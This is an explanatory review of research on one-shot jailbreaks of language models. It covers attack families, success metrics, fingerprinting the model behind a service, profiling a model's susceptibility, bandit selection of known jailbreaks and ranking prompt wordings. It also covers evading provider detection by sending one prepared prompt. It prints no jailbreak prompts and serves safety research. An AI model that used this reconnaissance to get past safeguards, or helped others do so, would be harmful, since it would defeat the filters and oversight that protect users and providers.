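# One-shot jailbreak attacks prepared by reconnaissance

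## What separates a one-shot jailbreak from a search?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give help its safeguards are meant to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. Many published jailbreak methods work by trial and error. A person or a program sends the model under attack, called the target model, one prompt after another until one works. In a one-shot attack, the attacker prepares one prompt for each harmful request, sends it, and does not revise it after seeing the answer. The preparation may include reconnaissance, which is gathering information about the target, such as which company's model runs behind a website or which kinds of framing that model tends to accept.

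At least in principle, the company running the model could notice a trial-and-error search from its run of failed attempts, whereas a one-shot attack produces only a single message.

### Where a refusal comes from

Language models learn from internet text, much of it objectionable. Developers therefore train them further so that they usually refuse harmful requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. The model still samples each response from a probability distribution, so the same request can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth.

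The operator of a product can add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that accompanies every message. The model receives one long text containing the system prompt, the user's message and some formatting, and the user controls only the message (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*).

Many products also put separate classifiers around the model. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic-language models, describes the two usual positions. An input classifier checks the user's prompt and can stop it before it reaches the model. An output classifier checks the response, either whole or piece by piece as the model generates it. In *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety design for small models, the rules for these checks sit in a configuration outside the model, so an operator can change them without retraining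 anything. The filters may therefore change between an attacker's reconnaissance and the attack.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests safeguards in Southeast Asian languages, reports that blocking inputs with a fixed refusal, which it calls the most common deployment, made responses safer but reduced how often users got a responsive answer. A classifier only produces a signal, so operators can choose how the application responds. For *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly released input classifier, the options include blocking the prompt, logging it and passing it to a human reviewer. Logs and reviews also allow a provider to warn, restrict or ban a customer whose messages keep triggering the classifiers. Such account enforcement works best against attackers who fail repeatedly.

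Published experiments often test only part of this stack. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) switched off the optional safety filter in Google's Gemini interface, reasoning that a real attacker would do the same. That is reasonable, but the results apply to the model and not to every product built on it.

### Counting a success

People who attack commercial systems generally have black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights, gradients or internal states. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with white-box access, where the attacker has the whole model and can compute on its parameters. A target call is one prompt sent to the target and one response received.

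A judge then has to decide whether the response amounted to harmful help. The judge may be a person, a trained classifier or another language model, and judges disagree. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) had three experts label 100 prompt-and-response pairs and compared six automated judges with the majority vote. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time, but it called 16% of the harmless pairs jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, did so for only 7% but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they preferred undercounting jailbreaks to overcounting them.

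Papers that report an attack success rate (ASR) also differ in what they count as a success. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) count only responses that GPT-4 scores 5 out of 5 for harmfulness. Hughes and colleagues count any response with information relevant to the request, even if it is incomplete.

An attack success rate (ASR) can be a share of prompts or a share of requests. In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues generated 800 prompts for each of 42 harmful requests, 33,600 in total, and reported the share of prompts that worked. In another, they reported the share of requests for which at least one prompt worked. By that measure, a request with 800 prompts could count as a success even if 799 of them failed. When the number of attempts matters, the clearest figure is ASR@B, the share of harmful requests that succeed within B calls to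 the target model, where B is 1 for a one-shot attack.

### The main families of attack

Before automated methods, people wrote jailbreaks by hand. Many were templates shared online, with fixed wording and a slot for any request. In July 2023 Zou and colleagues automated the work with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It adds a suffix of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the request, then uses the gradients of open models to swap tokens until the models are likely to begin their response by agreeing. Zou and colleagues then sent the finished suffix to commercial models.

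That October, Chao and colleagues introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which doesn't use gradients. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker model uses the whole exchange to write another prompt. Two months later, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended this approach into a tree search called TAP, which produces several variants at each step, discards the weak ones before they reach the target, and bases the next round on the best of the rest.

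Persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP), which Zeng and colleagues introduced in January 2024, restate the request using one of 40 techniques from research on human persuasion. Best-of-N, which Hughes and colleagues introduced in December 2024, is the crudest of these methods. It makes small random changes to how the request looks and keeps sending versions until one works.

### Two questions

Two questions sort these methods. How many target calls does each harmful request use? And do the target's answers shape the next prompt?

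| Attack | Target calls per harmful request | Do answers shape the next prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| One finished GCG suffix, sent to a commercial model | 1 | No |
| PAIR, as Chao and colleagues ran it | Up to 90 | Yes |
| TAP against GPT-4, in Mehrotra and colleagues | 28.8 on average | Yes |
| PAP, in the ten-trial test of Zeng and colleagues | Up to 400 | No, they only decide when to stop |
| Best-of-N, in Hughes and colleagues | Up to 10,000 | No, they only decide when to stop |

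A one-shot attack makes one call per request, while an iterative search makes many and uses the answers to choose or rewrite the next prompt. Best-of-N is repeated sampling, which falls between the two because it makes many calls but uses a refusal only as a signal to try again.

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, used a similar division in a benchmark. They reproduced 30 published attacks, ran them against the same ten models, and labelled each by its search strategy. Single-pass methods construct one prompt, possibly with help from other models, and do not loop to compare candidates. Sampling methods draw random variants and keep those that work. Stateful methods change the prompt between attempts according to stored history or a fixed rotation, ignoring the target's answers. Victim-in-the-loop methods, such as PAIR and TAP, query the target repeatedly and refine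 the prompt. They labelled 16 of the 30 attacks single-pass and six victim-in-the-loop.

A second label, "carrier", records how the prompt packages the request, for instance as a story, a paraphrase or a structured document. Carrier and search vary independently, as two uses of persuasion show. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) generated 1,000 persuasive prompts in advance, five for each of 200 requests, as material for a reusable test. *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2025) used techniques from the same list of 40 in a loop that fed each attempt's score into the next.

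A single-pass attack involves no search, but it isn't always one-shot. Fang and colleagues mark three of their single-pass attacks as multi-turn, so each needs several calls to the target.

Victim-in-the-loop attacks, which use feedback from the target, did best on average across all ten models, at 60.3%. On GPT-5.1, however, they averaged 26.8%, while sampling attacks averaged 50.9%. Fang and colleagues suggest that some models are more vulnerable to repeated attempts than to refinement. The evidence for that is thin, because the benchmark has only five sampling attacks, and two of them are variants of one method that scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three average about 23.5%, slightly below the victim-in-the-loop average.

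### Cases near the line

Suppose an attacker has eight fixed templates and tries them in turn on the same request, stopping at the first success. This is not an iterative search, because no template changes in response to the target's answers. It is not one-shot either, because it can take eight target calls, and the extra calls raise the chance of success. If each template worked 10% of the time, independently of the others, the eight together would succeed 57% of the time. Real templates probably fail on the same difficult requests, which would lower the figure. When Chao and colleagues tested ten popular templates, they avoided this inflation by reporting the average for a single template, which was 20% on GPT-3.5 and 3% on GPT-4. They also warned that choosing the most successful templates had biased the result upward. The attack would be one-shot if the attacker knew beforehand which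 of the eight templates to send and sent only that one.

Best-of-N is the same case with a much longer list. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Hughes and colleagues got harmful help on 1 of 159 requests (0.6%) by asking once in plain words. With 100 random variants per request the rate was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. A winning variant usually can't be relied on to work again in a single call. When Hughes and colleagues resent successful prompts, they got harmful answers only about 20% of the time, so a good part of the original success was luck in the sampling.

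A prompt that the attacker rewrites hundreds of times offline and sends once is still a one-shot attack, because both questions concern only the target. GCG works this way when the attacker optimises the suffix on open models and then sends it to a commercial one. The open models serve as surrogate models, which the attacker controls and uses in place of the target. PAIR can work the same way. Chao and colleagues used it to search for prompts that worked against Vicuna, an open model, then sent those prompts to GPT-4 as one-shot attacks, and 27% worked.

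Learning can also carry over from one request to another. In their ten-trial test, Zeng and colleagues used a rewriting model they had trained on 230 prompts from their earlier experiment, all of which had succeeded against GPT-3.5. So even the first prompt for a new request to GPT-3.5 was partly based on that model's past answers. Sending only that first prompt would still be a one-shot attack under a per-request definition, although GPT-3.5's provider could in principle have noticed the earlier traffic.

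The last case is a conversation condensed into a single prompt. Skilled people often jailbreak a model over several turns, adjusting as they go. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how well such an attack still works when all the human turns arrive at once. They used a dataset of 537 successful conversations by professional red-teamers (testers who attack a system to expose its weaknesses). They combined the human turns of each conversation into one message, using three fixed layouts, and sent the results to four models. For comparison, they also replayed the original conversations turn by turn. A version of GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.25 counted as a success.

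| Model | Original conversation | One layout, one call | Best of three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

The abstract's range of 70.6% to 95.9% comes from the last column, which takes the most harmful of three answers. It therefore describes three target calls per request, although the title implies one. With a single layout, the range is 59.2% to 88.8%. That is still high, and about level with replaying the original conversations, which a single layout beat in six of the twelve pairings of model and layout. On the stricter count that Ha and colleagues also report, which includes only answers with the maximum harmfulness score, a single layout won in two of the twelve.

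The comparison is also limited because the conversations were recordings, so nobody was adjusting to the model under test. A live red-teamer might have done better than 71.5% on GPT-4o. The folded prompts also depend on the work of the people who found those conversations by talking to earlier targets. Ha and colleagues did establish that, at least on these four models, a script can keep most of its effectiveness without the back-and-forth. All four models date from 2024, so the success rates should not be used as estimates for current models.

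### Reconnaissance is a separate matter

The definition of a one-shot attack does not require the attacker to know anything about the target. Someone who pastes a public template into an unfamiliar chatbot once has made a one-shot attack without reconnaissance.

Attackers can also do reconnaissance without delivering the attack in one shot. Zeng and colleagues' large first experiment was in effect a survey of GPT-3.5's weak points, showing, for example, that appeals to logic worked well on requests for unauthorised legal practice and less well on political campaigning. Their later attack still ran through all 40 techniques for every request. Best-of-N uses neither reconnaissance nor one-shot delivery. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), an analysis of the method, lists as a strength that the attacker needs no information about the target's inner workings.

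Knowledge of the target becomes valuable when the attacker can send only one prompt. The experiments in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) indicate that models differ in which principles of persuasion work on them, so an attacker who knows the model would have a reason to choose one framing over another. *Jailbreak Foundry* reports an even wider spread between models. One of its single-pass attacks succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and on 100% of requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo. Finding out beforehand which of these two models is the target would remove most of the attacker's uncertainty about whether that attack will work.

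## What can an attacker learn about a model before attacking it?

Developers and researchers publish some of what an attacker would want to know about a target model. The attacker has to infer the rest from the model's answers. An attacker can infer which model it is, how easily it gives harmful help in general, or which known attack works best on it. The later items in this list tend to be more useful for preparing a single prompt, but they also tend to take more queries to infer.

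### Public documents

Many developers release a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it, what risks they found and which safeguards they added. Usage policies list what customers may not do with it. An attacker can infer from these documents which subjects the developer probably trained the model to refuse. That inference is fairly reliable for broad subjects but much weaker for any particular prompt, because the model may not behave as the developer wants.

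Published test results are more specific. An attacker whose target is among the ten models in the *Jailbreak Foundry* benchmark can start from its results. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) note in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* that an attacker could use open evaluations such as theirs in the same way. But such results go out of date. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) warn in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* that their figures depend on particular versions of commercial models, some of which providers have since deprecated.

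Documents give an attacker the least information about the product built around a model. Some system prompts are in public collections, and Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) took ten of their test prompts in *AdaptPrint* from GitHub. But providers rarely publish how their filters work, which is one reason Shukla and colleagues give for testing mostly open models. Operators don't always say which model they use, either. Li and colleagues list several reasons, including easier upgrades and less exposure to attacks tailored to one model.

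### Which model is it?

Fingerprinting means identifying the model behind an interface from its answers. *FDLLM* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares it to an early step in ordinary security testing, working out a machine's operating system from how it responds. With language models, the clues are in the text, such as rare word choices and punctuation habits.

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, give a formal definition. An auditor has a distribution of possible queries D, a budget of n queries, and a decision rule g. The procedure has three steps:

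1. Draw n queries, q₁ to qₙ, from D.
2. Send them to the service and collect the responses, r₁ to rₙ. Each response is itself a random draw from whatever distribution the hidden model gives for that query.
3. Apply g to the responses and the name of the claimed model. The rule returns 1 if it accepts the claim and 0 if it rejects it.

The budget matters because the auditor pays for every query, and more queries generally make the decision more accurate.

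This is a yes-or-no test because Zhang and colleagues had in mind an honest customer who pays for a premium model and wants to check that the provider isn't serving a cheaper one. Model owners can also use fingerprinting to look for services that break a licence. An attacker usually needs to find out which of all the likely models this is, so the rule has to pick from a list of candidates, and ideally it can also return "none of these".

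Li and colleagues built AdaptPrint for that harder task. It first sends the service and each candidate model the same ordinary question on the service's subject, such as shopping or databases, and compares each candidate's answer with the service's. Next, it gives each candidate part of the service's answer to continue and compares the continuation with what the service wrote. Finally, it sends the service and the candidates a follow-up question about the first answer and compares their replies. Each comparison combines similarity of meaning with overlap in short runs of words, and the method picks the candidate with the highest total.

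The continuation step is based on the idea that a model predicts its own writing better than it predicts other models' writing. Li and colleagues checked this on four open models before building the method, and each model generally assigned the highest probability to text it had generated itself.

The main test combined 12 models with 18 system prompts to make 216 services to identify, and used 27 candidate models. It compared AdaptPrint with three earlier methods, whose reference answers came from the candidates running under one general system prompt.

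| Method | Correct model ranked first | Correct model in top five |
|---|---|---|
| MET | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| LLMmap | 36.6% | 74.1% |
| ZeroPrint | 48.1% | 76.9% |
| AdaptPrint, one starting question | 56.0–65.7% | 86.6–89.4% |
| AdaptPrint, three starting questions | 80.6% | 92.1% |

A random guess would be right 3.7% of the time. MET did badly partly because it is a statistical test of whether two sets of responses come from the same model, and it often gave many candidates the same score. The gap between AdaptPrint and ZeroPrint also depends on the setting. When Li and colleagues gave the earlier methods reference answers from many system prompts and reduced the candidates to 12, ZeroPrint reached 78.2% and AdaptPrint 87.0%. Much of AdaptPrint's advantage therefore seems to come from handling system prompts for which it has no reference answers.

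Each starting question needs two calls to the target, so the best result took six calls. The whole procedure cost about $0.044 per target, including the calls to the candidates. Li and colleagues also found that common guardrails flagged several of LLMmap's fixed probes but very few of their own questions, which is relevant to whether a provider could notice profiling.

The candidates included commercial models such as GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Amazon's Nova Micro, so the evidence isn't limited to open models. But it leans towards small, inexpensive ones, and the researchers configured the 216 services themselves. Their only live test, on a Python chatbot on Poe (a site that hosts many bots), was encouraging. After two queries, AdaptPrint correctly identified the chatbot's model as GPT-4o-mini, which the bot's page already disclosed.

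An attacker may be able to identify the model behind a service without querying it, if the service has already published enough of the model's text. Fu and colleagues trained a classifier on 90,000 English and Chinese samples from 20 models. After a little extra training on labelled samples from newly released models, it identified those models with 95% average accuracy. On a harder set of question-and-answer texts, where different models wrote very similar answers, its F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false identifications) was only 49.9%. Polishing the text lowered F1 by 27.3%, and translating it lowered F1 by 54.5%.

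### Why fingerprints fail

Randomness in the model's answers is the most basic problem. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how it affects ZeroPrint, a method that makes small word changes to a query and records how the responses shift. The task was to decide whether one model derives from another, for example through fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset). They tested the method on 149 versions of seven open models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters.

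Shao and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a related pair of models gets a higher similarity score than an unrelated pair. Random guessing would score 0.5. When they sent each query once, the AUC was 0.607. Sending each query 20 times and averaging the responses raised it to 0.720 but took 200 calls, and further repeats helped little. Even then, with a threshold that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs, the method recognised only 36.6% of related ones. A method with access to the models' internals scored 0.896, so much of the identifying information evidently either never reaches the outputs or is hard to recover from them.

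These results look much worse than AdaptPrint's, but picking a known model from a list is easier than recognising a descendant that somebody has retrained, merged with another model or put behind a different system prompt. Li and colleagues also ran a small test on descendants, using two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B under six sampling settings each. AdaptPrint ranked the original model first in 8 of the 12 cases.

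A provider can also fake a fingerprint. Zhang and colleagues showed how a dishonest provider could fine-tune a weak model so that an auditor mistakes it for a stronger one. They assumed that the provider knows how the auditor chooses queries and makes the decision, though not the exact queries. For one pair of models, Gemma 1.1 2B posing as Gemma 1.1 7B, three fingerprinting methods accepted the claim at these rates:

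| Method | Weak model before tuning | Weak model after tuning | Real 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 12.0% | 95.0% | 92.0% |
| LLM-idiosyncrasies | 7.2% | 58.5% | 98.8% |
| MET | 6.7% | 23.3% | 100.0% |

LLMmap accepted the impostor as the real 7B model slightly more often than it accepted the real model itself. The impostor's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed at 38%, compared with 59% for the real model, so the customer would still be getting the weaker model.

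Zhang and colleagues explain this with a bound on a single layer of the network. Let R be the difference between the strong model's weights and the weak model's in that layer, and suppose the provider can afford only a small update of rank r (roughly, one that can correct r independent directions). The best achievable average squared error on the auditor's queries is then at most

‖R‖² × (λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + …),

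where the λs measure how much the queries vary along each direction, from most to least. If the probes all resemble one another, nearly all their variation lies in the first few directions, the sum is close to zero, and a small update is enough. LLMmap's probes are few and similar. This is a result about one linear layer, so it explains the pattern without proving that whole models must behave this way.

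The experiments covered only small open models, and faking a fingerprint across model families was less reliable. When a small Gemma model imitated Qwen2 7B, the tuned version never fooled LLMmap, though it fooled LLM-idiosyncrasies 95.2% of the time. An attacker misled by a faked fingerprint could use the one attempt on a prompt prepared for the wrong model.

Even without disguising a model, a provider can make its fingerprint unreliable by changing which model answers queries. Li and colleagues assume that the same model answers throughout a probing session, but they acknowledge that this may not hold for services that route each query to one of several models. On such a service, an attacker could fingerprint one model with a harmless shopping question, but the harmful request could go to another. Fingerprints also go out of date over time as providers upgrade their models.

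### How easily does it give harmful help?

Even when an attacker correctly identifies a model, its vulnerability can vary widely with the system prompt. Helm and colleagues tested attacks on Gemma 3 4B, an open model, under 100 different system prompts. Perfect fingerprinting would have returned the same name for all 100 versions, but the attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%.

A framework called behavioural geometry profiles models by placing them on a kind of map, where models that answer alike are close together. The main experiment, from May 2026, covered 82 models from 24 providers, including commercial models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though not the newest ones.

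To build the map, Helm and colleagues send the same m probes to every model. An embedding model (which turns text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning) converts each response into a vector, so each model ends up with a table containing one row per probe. The distance between two models with tables A and B is

‖A − B‖ / √m,

where ‖A − B‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared differences between the tables. A standard technique, multidimensional scaling, then gives each model a position in eight dimensions that roughly preserves those distances. A new model's susceptibility can be predicted from models nearby whose success rates are already known.

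The full evaluation used 2,622 prompts, nearly all adversarial. Helm and colleagues repeatedly treated 50 models as known and 29 as new, and tried to identify the most susceptible quarter using a few probes. They combined the map's prediction with the success rate on the probes. With 50 probes, about 2% of the full set, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.94, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would score about 0.25. With 10 probes, it was 0.84.

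The map accounts for only part of the 0.94. With 50 probes, counting successes alone works almost as well as the combined method, which gave that count 84% of the weight. Adding the map reduced the average error in the predicted success rate by only 0.3 percentage points. The map is most useful when an attacker can send very few probes. With five, it reduced the error by about five points, because a count out of five is very noisy.

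The probes don't have to be harmful. Maps built from the non-harmful category predicted success rates about as well as maps built from a typical harmful category. Helm and colleagues suggest that developers could therefore estimate a model's safety without exposing it to harmful content. The finding is just as relevant to reconnaissance, where other researchers have used benign answers for a different purpose, training surrogate models. However, these probes came from a dataset of attacks in which GPT-4o had labelled some of the underlying intents non-harmful, so they may not resemble ordinary customer questions.

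The success measure is also loose. Helm and colleagues' keyword judge counts any response of at least ten characters as a jailbreak if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases, so a useless answer can count. When they repeated the analysis on a sample of prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, success rates were lower but the models ranked similarly (a correlation of 0.87), so the ranking is more trustworthy than the rates.

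The same map can help a defender. Helm and colleagues tested a defence that places one example of an attack and a refusal before every prompt. They chose the best of 220 examples for each of 23 models, then tried those examples on other models. The defence transferred better between models that were closer on the map. On 30 models, using the nearest neighbour's defence lowered the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for a defence from another model by the same provider. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the two reductions were closer, at 22.1 and 21.2 points. Using three well-chosen models gave nearly all the benefit of using all 23.

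This defence also makes models refuse harmless requests. Among the models for which the researchers had optimised an example, compliance with non-harmful prompts fell from 73% to 41%, as measured by the keyword judge. On attacks held back from the optimisation, harmful answers fell by about as much as unnecessary refusals rose. The experiment therefore supports the claim that similar models respond similarly to the same intervention, but it gives little reason to use this particular defence.

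A susceptibility score can help an attacker choose the weakest of several services, but it doesn't indicate which attack to use, so it helps little in preparing a single prompt.

### Which known attack works best on it?

Choosing among known attacks by trying them is what statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem. Suppose attacks A, B and C succeed 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, but the attacker doesn't know these rates. Trying each attack ten times would produce about ten successes, while using C for all 30 tries would produce about 18. The shortfall of about eight is called regret, and a good strategy keeps it small.

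Stopping the trial early is risky. After three tries each, A might have no successes, B two and C only one, and committing to B then would lose half the achievable success rate. A bandit algorithm increasingly picks the options that have worked while occasionally trying the others. Some algorithms keep a probability for each option and adjust it after every result. Another, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the option with the highest draw. An option with few tries has a wide range, so it still gets chosen sometimes.

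Shukla and colleagues applied this idea in June 2026 to 70 publicly known jailbreaks and 15 open-weight models of 270 million to 120 billion parameters. In the exploration phase, the algorithm took one harmful request at a time, chose one jailbreak, and learned from a judge model whether the response was harmful. In the exploitation phase, it stopped learning and chose jailbreaks for 1,239 new requests.

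The exploration took 9,036 queries per model in the main experiments. The abstract describes this as "a small number of queries", but it is small only compared with the 632,520 needed to try all 70 jailbreaks on every request. The exploitation phase is one-shot because it makes one attempt per new request, but by then the attacker has sent thousands of harmful requests, which a commercial provider could notice.

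The headline 97% average success rate is an ASR@5, meaning it allows five different jailbreaks per request. Single-try success rates are lower and depend on the algorithm. In a version of the experiment described below, Thompson sampling averaged 84.6% and another algorithm, EXP3, averaged 73.0%. Plain requests with no jailbreak succeeded 44% of the time, and the strongest single jailbreak averaged about 73%. Thompson sampling therefore beat the strongest single jailbreak by roughly 12 points, while EXP3 did no better than that jailbreak.

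The trial is more valuable against some models than averages suggest. On GPT-OSS-20B, a jailbreak that did well on most other models succeeded only 6% of the time, so an attacker relying on its reputation would have chosen badly. Thompson sampling found others that raised the rate to 49%. Learning about the particular target adds much less where one popular jailbreak works on nearly everything.

Shukla and colleagues then tested how well the learning carries over to a new subject. They left one of six domains (finance, healthcare, education, cybersecurity, law and public harm) out of the exploration, then attacked only that domain. This subject ablation produced the single-try averages above. Average success stayed within about six percentage points of the standard setting, so the algorithms evidently learned more about the model than about the subject.

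In the model ablation, the attacker explored on one model and attacked another. Exploring on Gemma 3 12B and then attacking Gemma 3 27B gave an 87% success rate, two percentage points lower than exploring on the 27B model itself. Exploring on Gemma 3 4B instead gave 82%. Transfer also worked between developers, with success rates of 83–91% when the attacker explored on Llama 3.3 70B and then attacked four Gemma models and a small DeepSeek model.

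This could mean that the models share specific weaknesses, or only that some jailbreaks work on most models. Of the 70 jailbreaks, 16 had an average success rate of at least 60% across all 15 models. Exploration on almost any model would probably turn up one of those 16, which would then work on many others. A better test would be to see whether exploration on a stand-in turns up the unusual jailbreaks that work on a model like GPT-OSS-20B, but the cross-developer examples that Shukla and colleagues highlight all have Gemma or DeepSeek models as targets.

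In another ablation, with only the ten weakest jailbreaks available, an attacker would have gained little over using no jailbreak. Several algorithms still reached a success rate of about 50%, compared with about 20% for choosing among the ten at random, but plain requests already succeeded 44% of the time.

It is also unclear how much the bandit algorithm contributes. A simpler plan with the same budget would try every jailbreak on the same 129 requests and keep the best. Shukla and colleagues argue against this plan with an example in which it ended up with a success rate of 5.1%, compared with 67.2% for Thompson sampling, but they deliberately put the requests in a misleading order. With requests in random order, 129 tries would usually measure each success rate to within about nine points, which is enough to find a good jailbreak, though not always the best one.

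There is little evidence on commercial models. Shukla and colleagues applied what EXP3 had learned on Llama 3.1 8B to Grok and got 21%. Results varied considerably with the model's settings and even the time of day, and the service's filters made it hard to tell what the model itself would have done. The main experiments also ran without random sampling, so a given prompt always got the same response. Feedback from a real service would be noisier, and learning would presumably be slower.

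### Predicting which wording will work

Even within one type of attack, some wordings work better than others. In *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which. They call their predictor a narrow safety proxy because it learns only to estimate how likely a prompt is to succeed, not to imitate the target's answers.

The experiment used one class of attack, in which the prompt breaks a harmful request into parts. For each of 80 harmful questions, 75 versions were generated, and each version was sent 20 times to each of Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model, for a total of 120,000 calls per model. Repeating each prompt made it possible to measure its success rate, and many of those rates were neither zero nor 100%.

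Predicting the rates directly worked poorly, because some subjects have much higher rates than others whatever the wording. The researchers therefore trained a copy of Llama 3 8B on an easier task. Given two prompts for the same question, it had to say which succeeded more often. Comparing prompts within a question removes the differences between subjects. To turn the pairwise predictions into a full ranking, they gave each prompt a score s and assumed that the probability of prompt i beating prompt j is

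1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

Equal scores give 50%, and the probability rises as the gap widens.

On 20 questions it hadn't seen in training, the predictor chose correctly 79% of the time for Llama 3 8B, 73% for Qwen and 69% for GPT-4o-mini. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was highest for Llama 3 8B, where the predictor and target were the same underlying model, and lowest for GPT-4o-mini, the one clearly closed commercial model of the three. The researchers had removed pairs whose success rates differed by less than 20 percentage points, so these figures don't cover the closest comparisons.

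Predicting whether the target would write a long response was easier, with 91% accuracy for GPT-4o-mini. Whether a long response is harmful depends on its content and on the judge. Here GPT-5-nano judged each response three times, and one "unsafe" verdict was enough to count it as a success.

Selecting prompts with the predictor moderately improved their success rate. On one set of questions, prompts succeeded on GPT-4o-mini 70.4% of the time on average, and the fifth that the predictor ranked highest succeeded 79.7% of the time. On a harder set, the rate rose from 42.5% to 49.7%. This would help an attacker who can send only one prompt, but about half of the selected prompts would still fail on the harder set.

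The predictor learned to rank variants of one attack, and Zhang and colleagues say they haven't verified whether other kinds are equally predictable. The title's suggestion that the predictor has captured the target's security logic therefore goes further than the evidence. The predictor also took far more calls than fingerprinting or a susceptibility estimate. Some of those calls are unavoidable, since each answer can reveal only a limited amount about the model that produced it.

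## How much information does an attack need?

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is what someone learns from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely. Identifying one of 27 equally likely models, the task in AdaptPrint, takes log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits.

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) uses this measure to derive a minimum number of queries for any attack on a language model, then compares that minimum with real attacks on seven models. The measurements are informative, but the proof has a gap that matters for jailbreaks.

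### The claimed minimum

Let T be what the attacker wants to find out, such as whether a prompt will get harmful help or what a hidden system prompt contains. Let Z be everything the service reveals in reply to one query. This always includes the answer's text and may include the model's reasoning or its token probabilities.

The mutual information I(Z;T) is the average amount by which seeing Z reduces uncertainty about T. It is zero if Z has nothing to do with T. It can't exceed the uncertainty the attacker started with, so for a yes-or-no question it is at most one bit. Noise makes it much smaller. A response that points to the right answer 90% of the time carries about 0.53 bits, and one that does so 60% of the time carries about 0.03.

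Kaneko and Baldwin's theorem states that an attacker who accepts a probability ε of being wrong needs at least

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

queries, where I is the leak from the most informative query available. For ε = 0.01, log₂(1/ε) is about 6.64. The minimum is therefore about 664 queries at 0.01 bits per query, 66 at 0.1 bits and 7 at 1 bit. Doubling the leak halves the number of queries. Greater certainty is cheap by comparison, since cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number.

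In the theorem's formula, the number of queries rises smoothly as the leak shrinks, without the jump "from quadratic to logarithmic" that the abstract attributes to a modest increase in disclosure. For an almost leak-free model, the introduction gives a different figure, roughly 1/ε queries, which isn't quadratic either.

### The gap in the proof

The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links errors to missing information. As Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it, someone who wants a small chance of error needs nearly as much information as there was uncertainty at the start. For a yes-or-no question, that means

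N × I ≥ H(T) − h(ε).

Here H(T) is the starting uncertainty, and h(ε) is the uncertainty that can remain if the attacker is allowed to be wrong with probability ε. When both answers are equally likely, H(T) is 1 bit. With ε = 0.01, h(ε) is about 0.08 bits, so the attacker needs about 0.92 bits in total.

Kaneko and Baldwin instead arrive at N × I ≥ log₂(1/ε), or 6.64 bits, but this bound doesn't follow from their argument. They correctly observe that the remaining uncertainty is less than log₂(1/ε), but substituting that into Fano's inequality gives N × I ≥ 1 − 6.64. The right side is negative, so the inequality places no constraint on N × I.

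| Leak per query | Claimed minimum | Minimum from Fano's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 bits | 664 | 92 |
| 0.1 bits | 66 | 9 |
| 1 bit | 7 | 1 |

*Minimum queries for an evenly balanced yes-or-no question with ε = 0.01, to the nearest whole number.*

The last row alone shows that the theorem is false for such questions. If one response carries a full bit about an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, it settles the question, and the other six queries are unnecessary. *Spore* (2026), which presents an attack for extracting private information from models, reuses the bound unchanged and notes the one-bit limit, but doesn't conclude that the theorem is false for these questions.

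The formula does better when T has many possible values. For K equally likely possibilities, Kaneko and Baldwin derive

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I,

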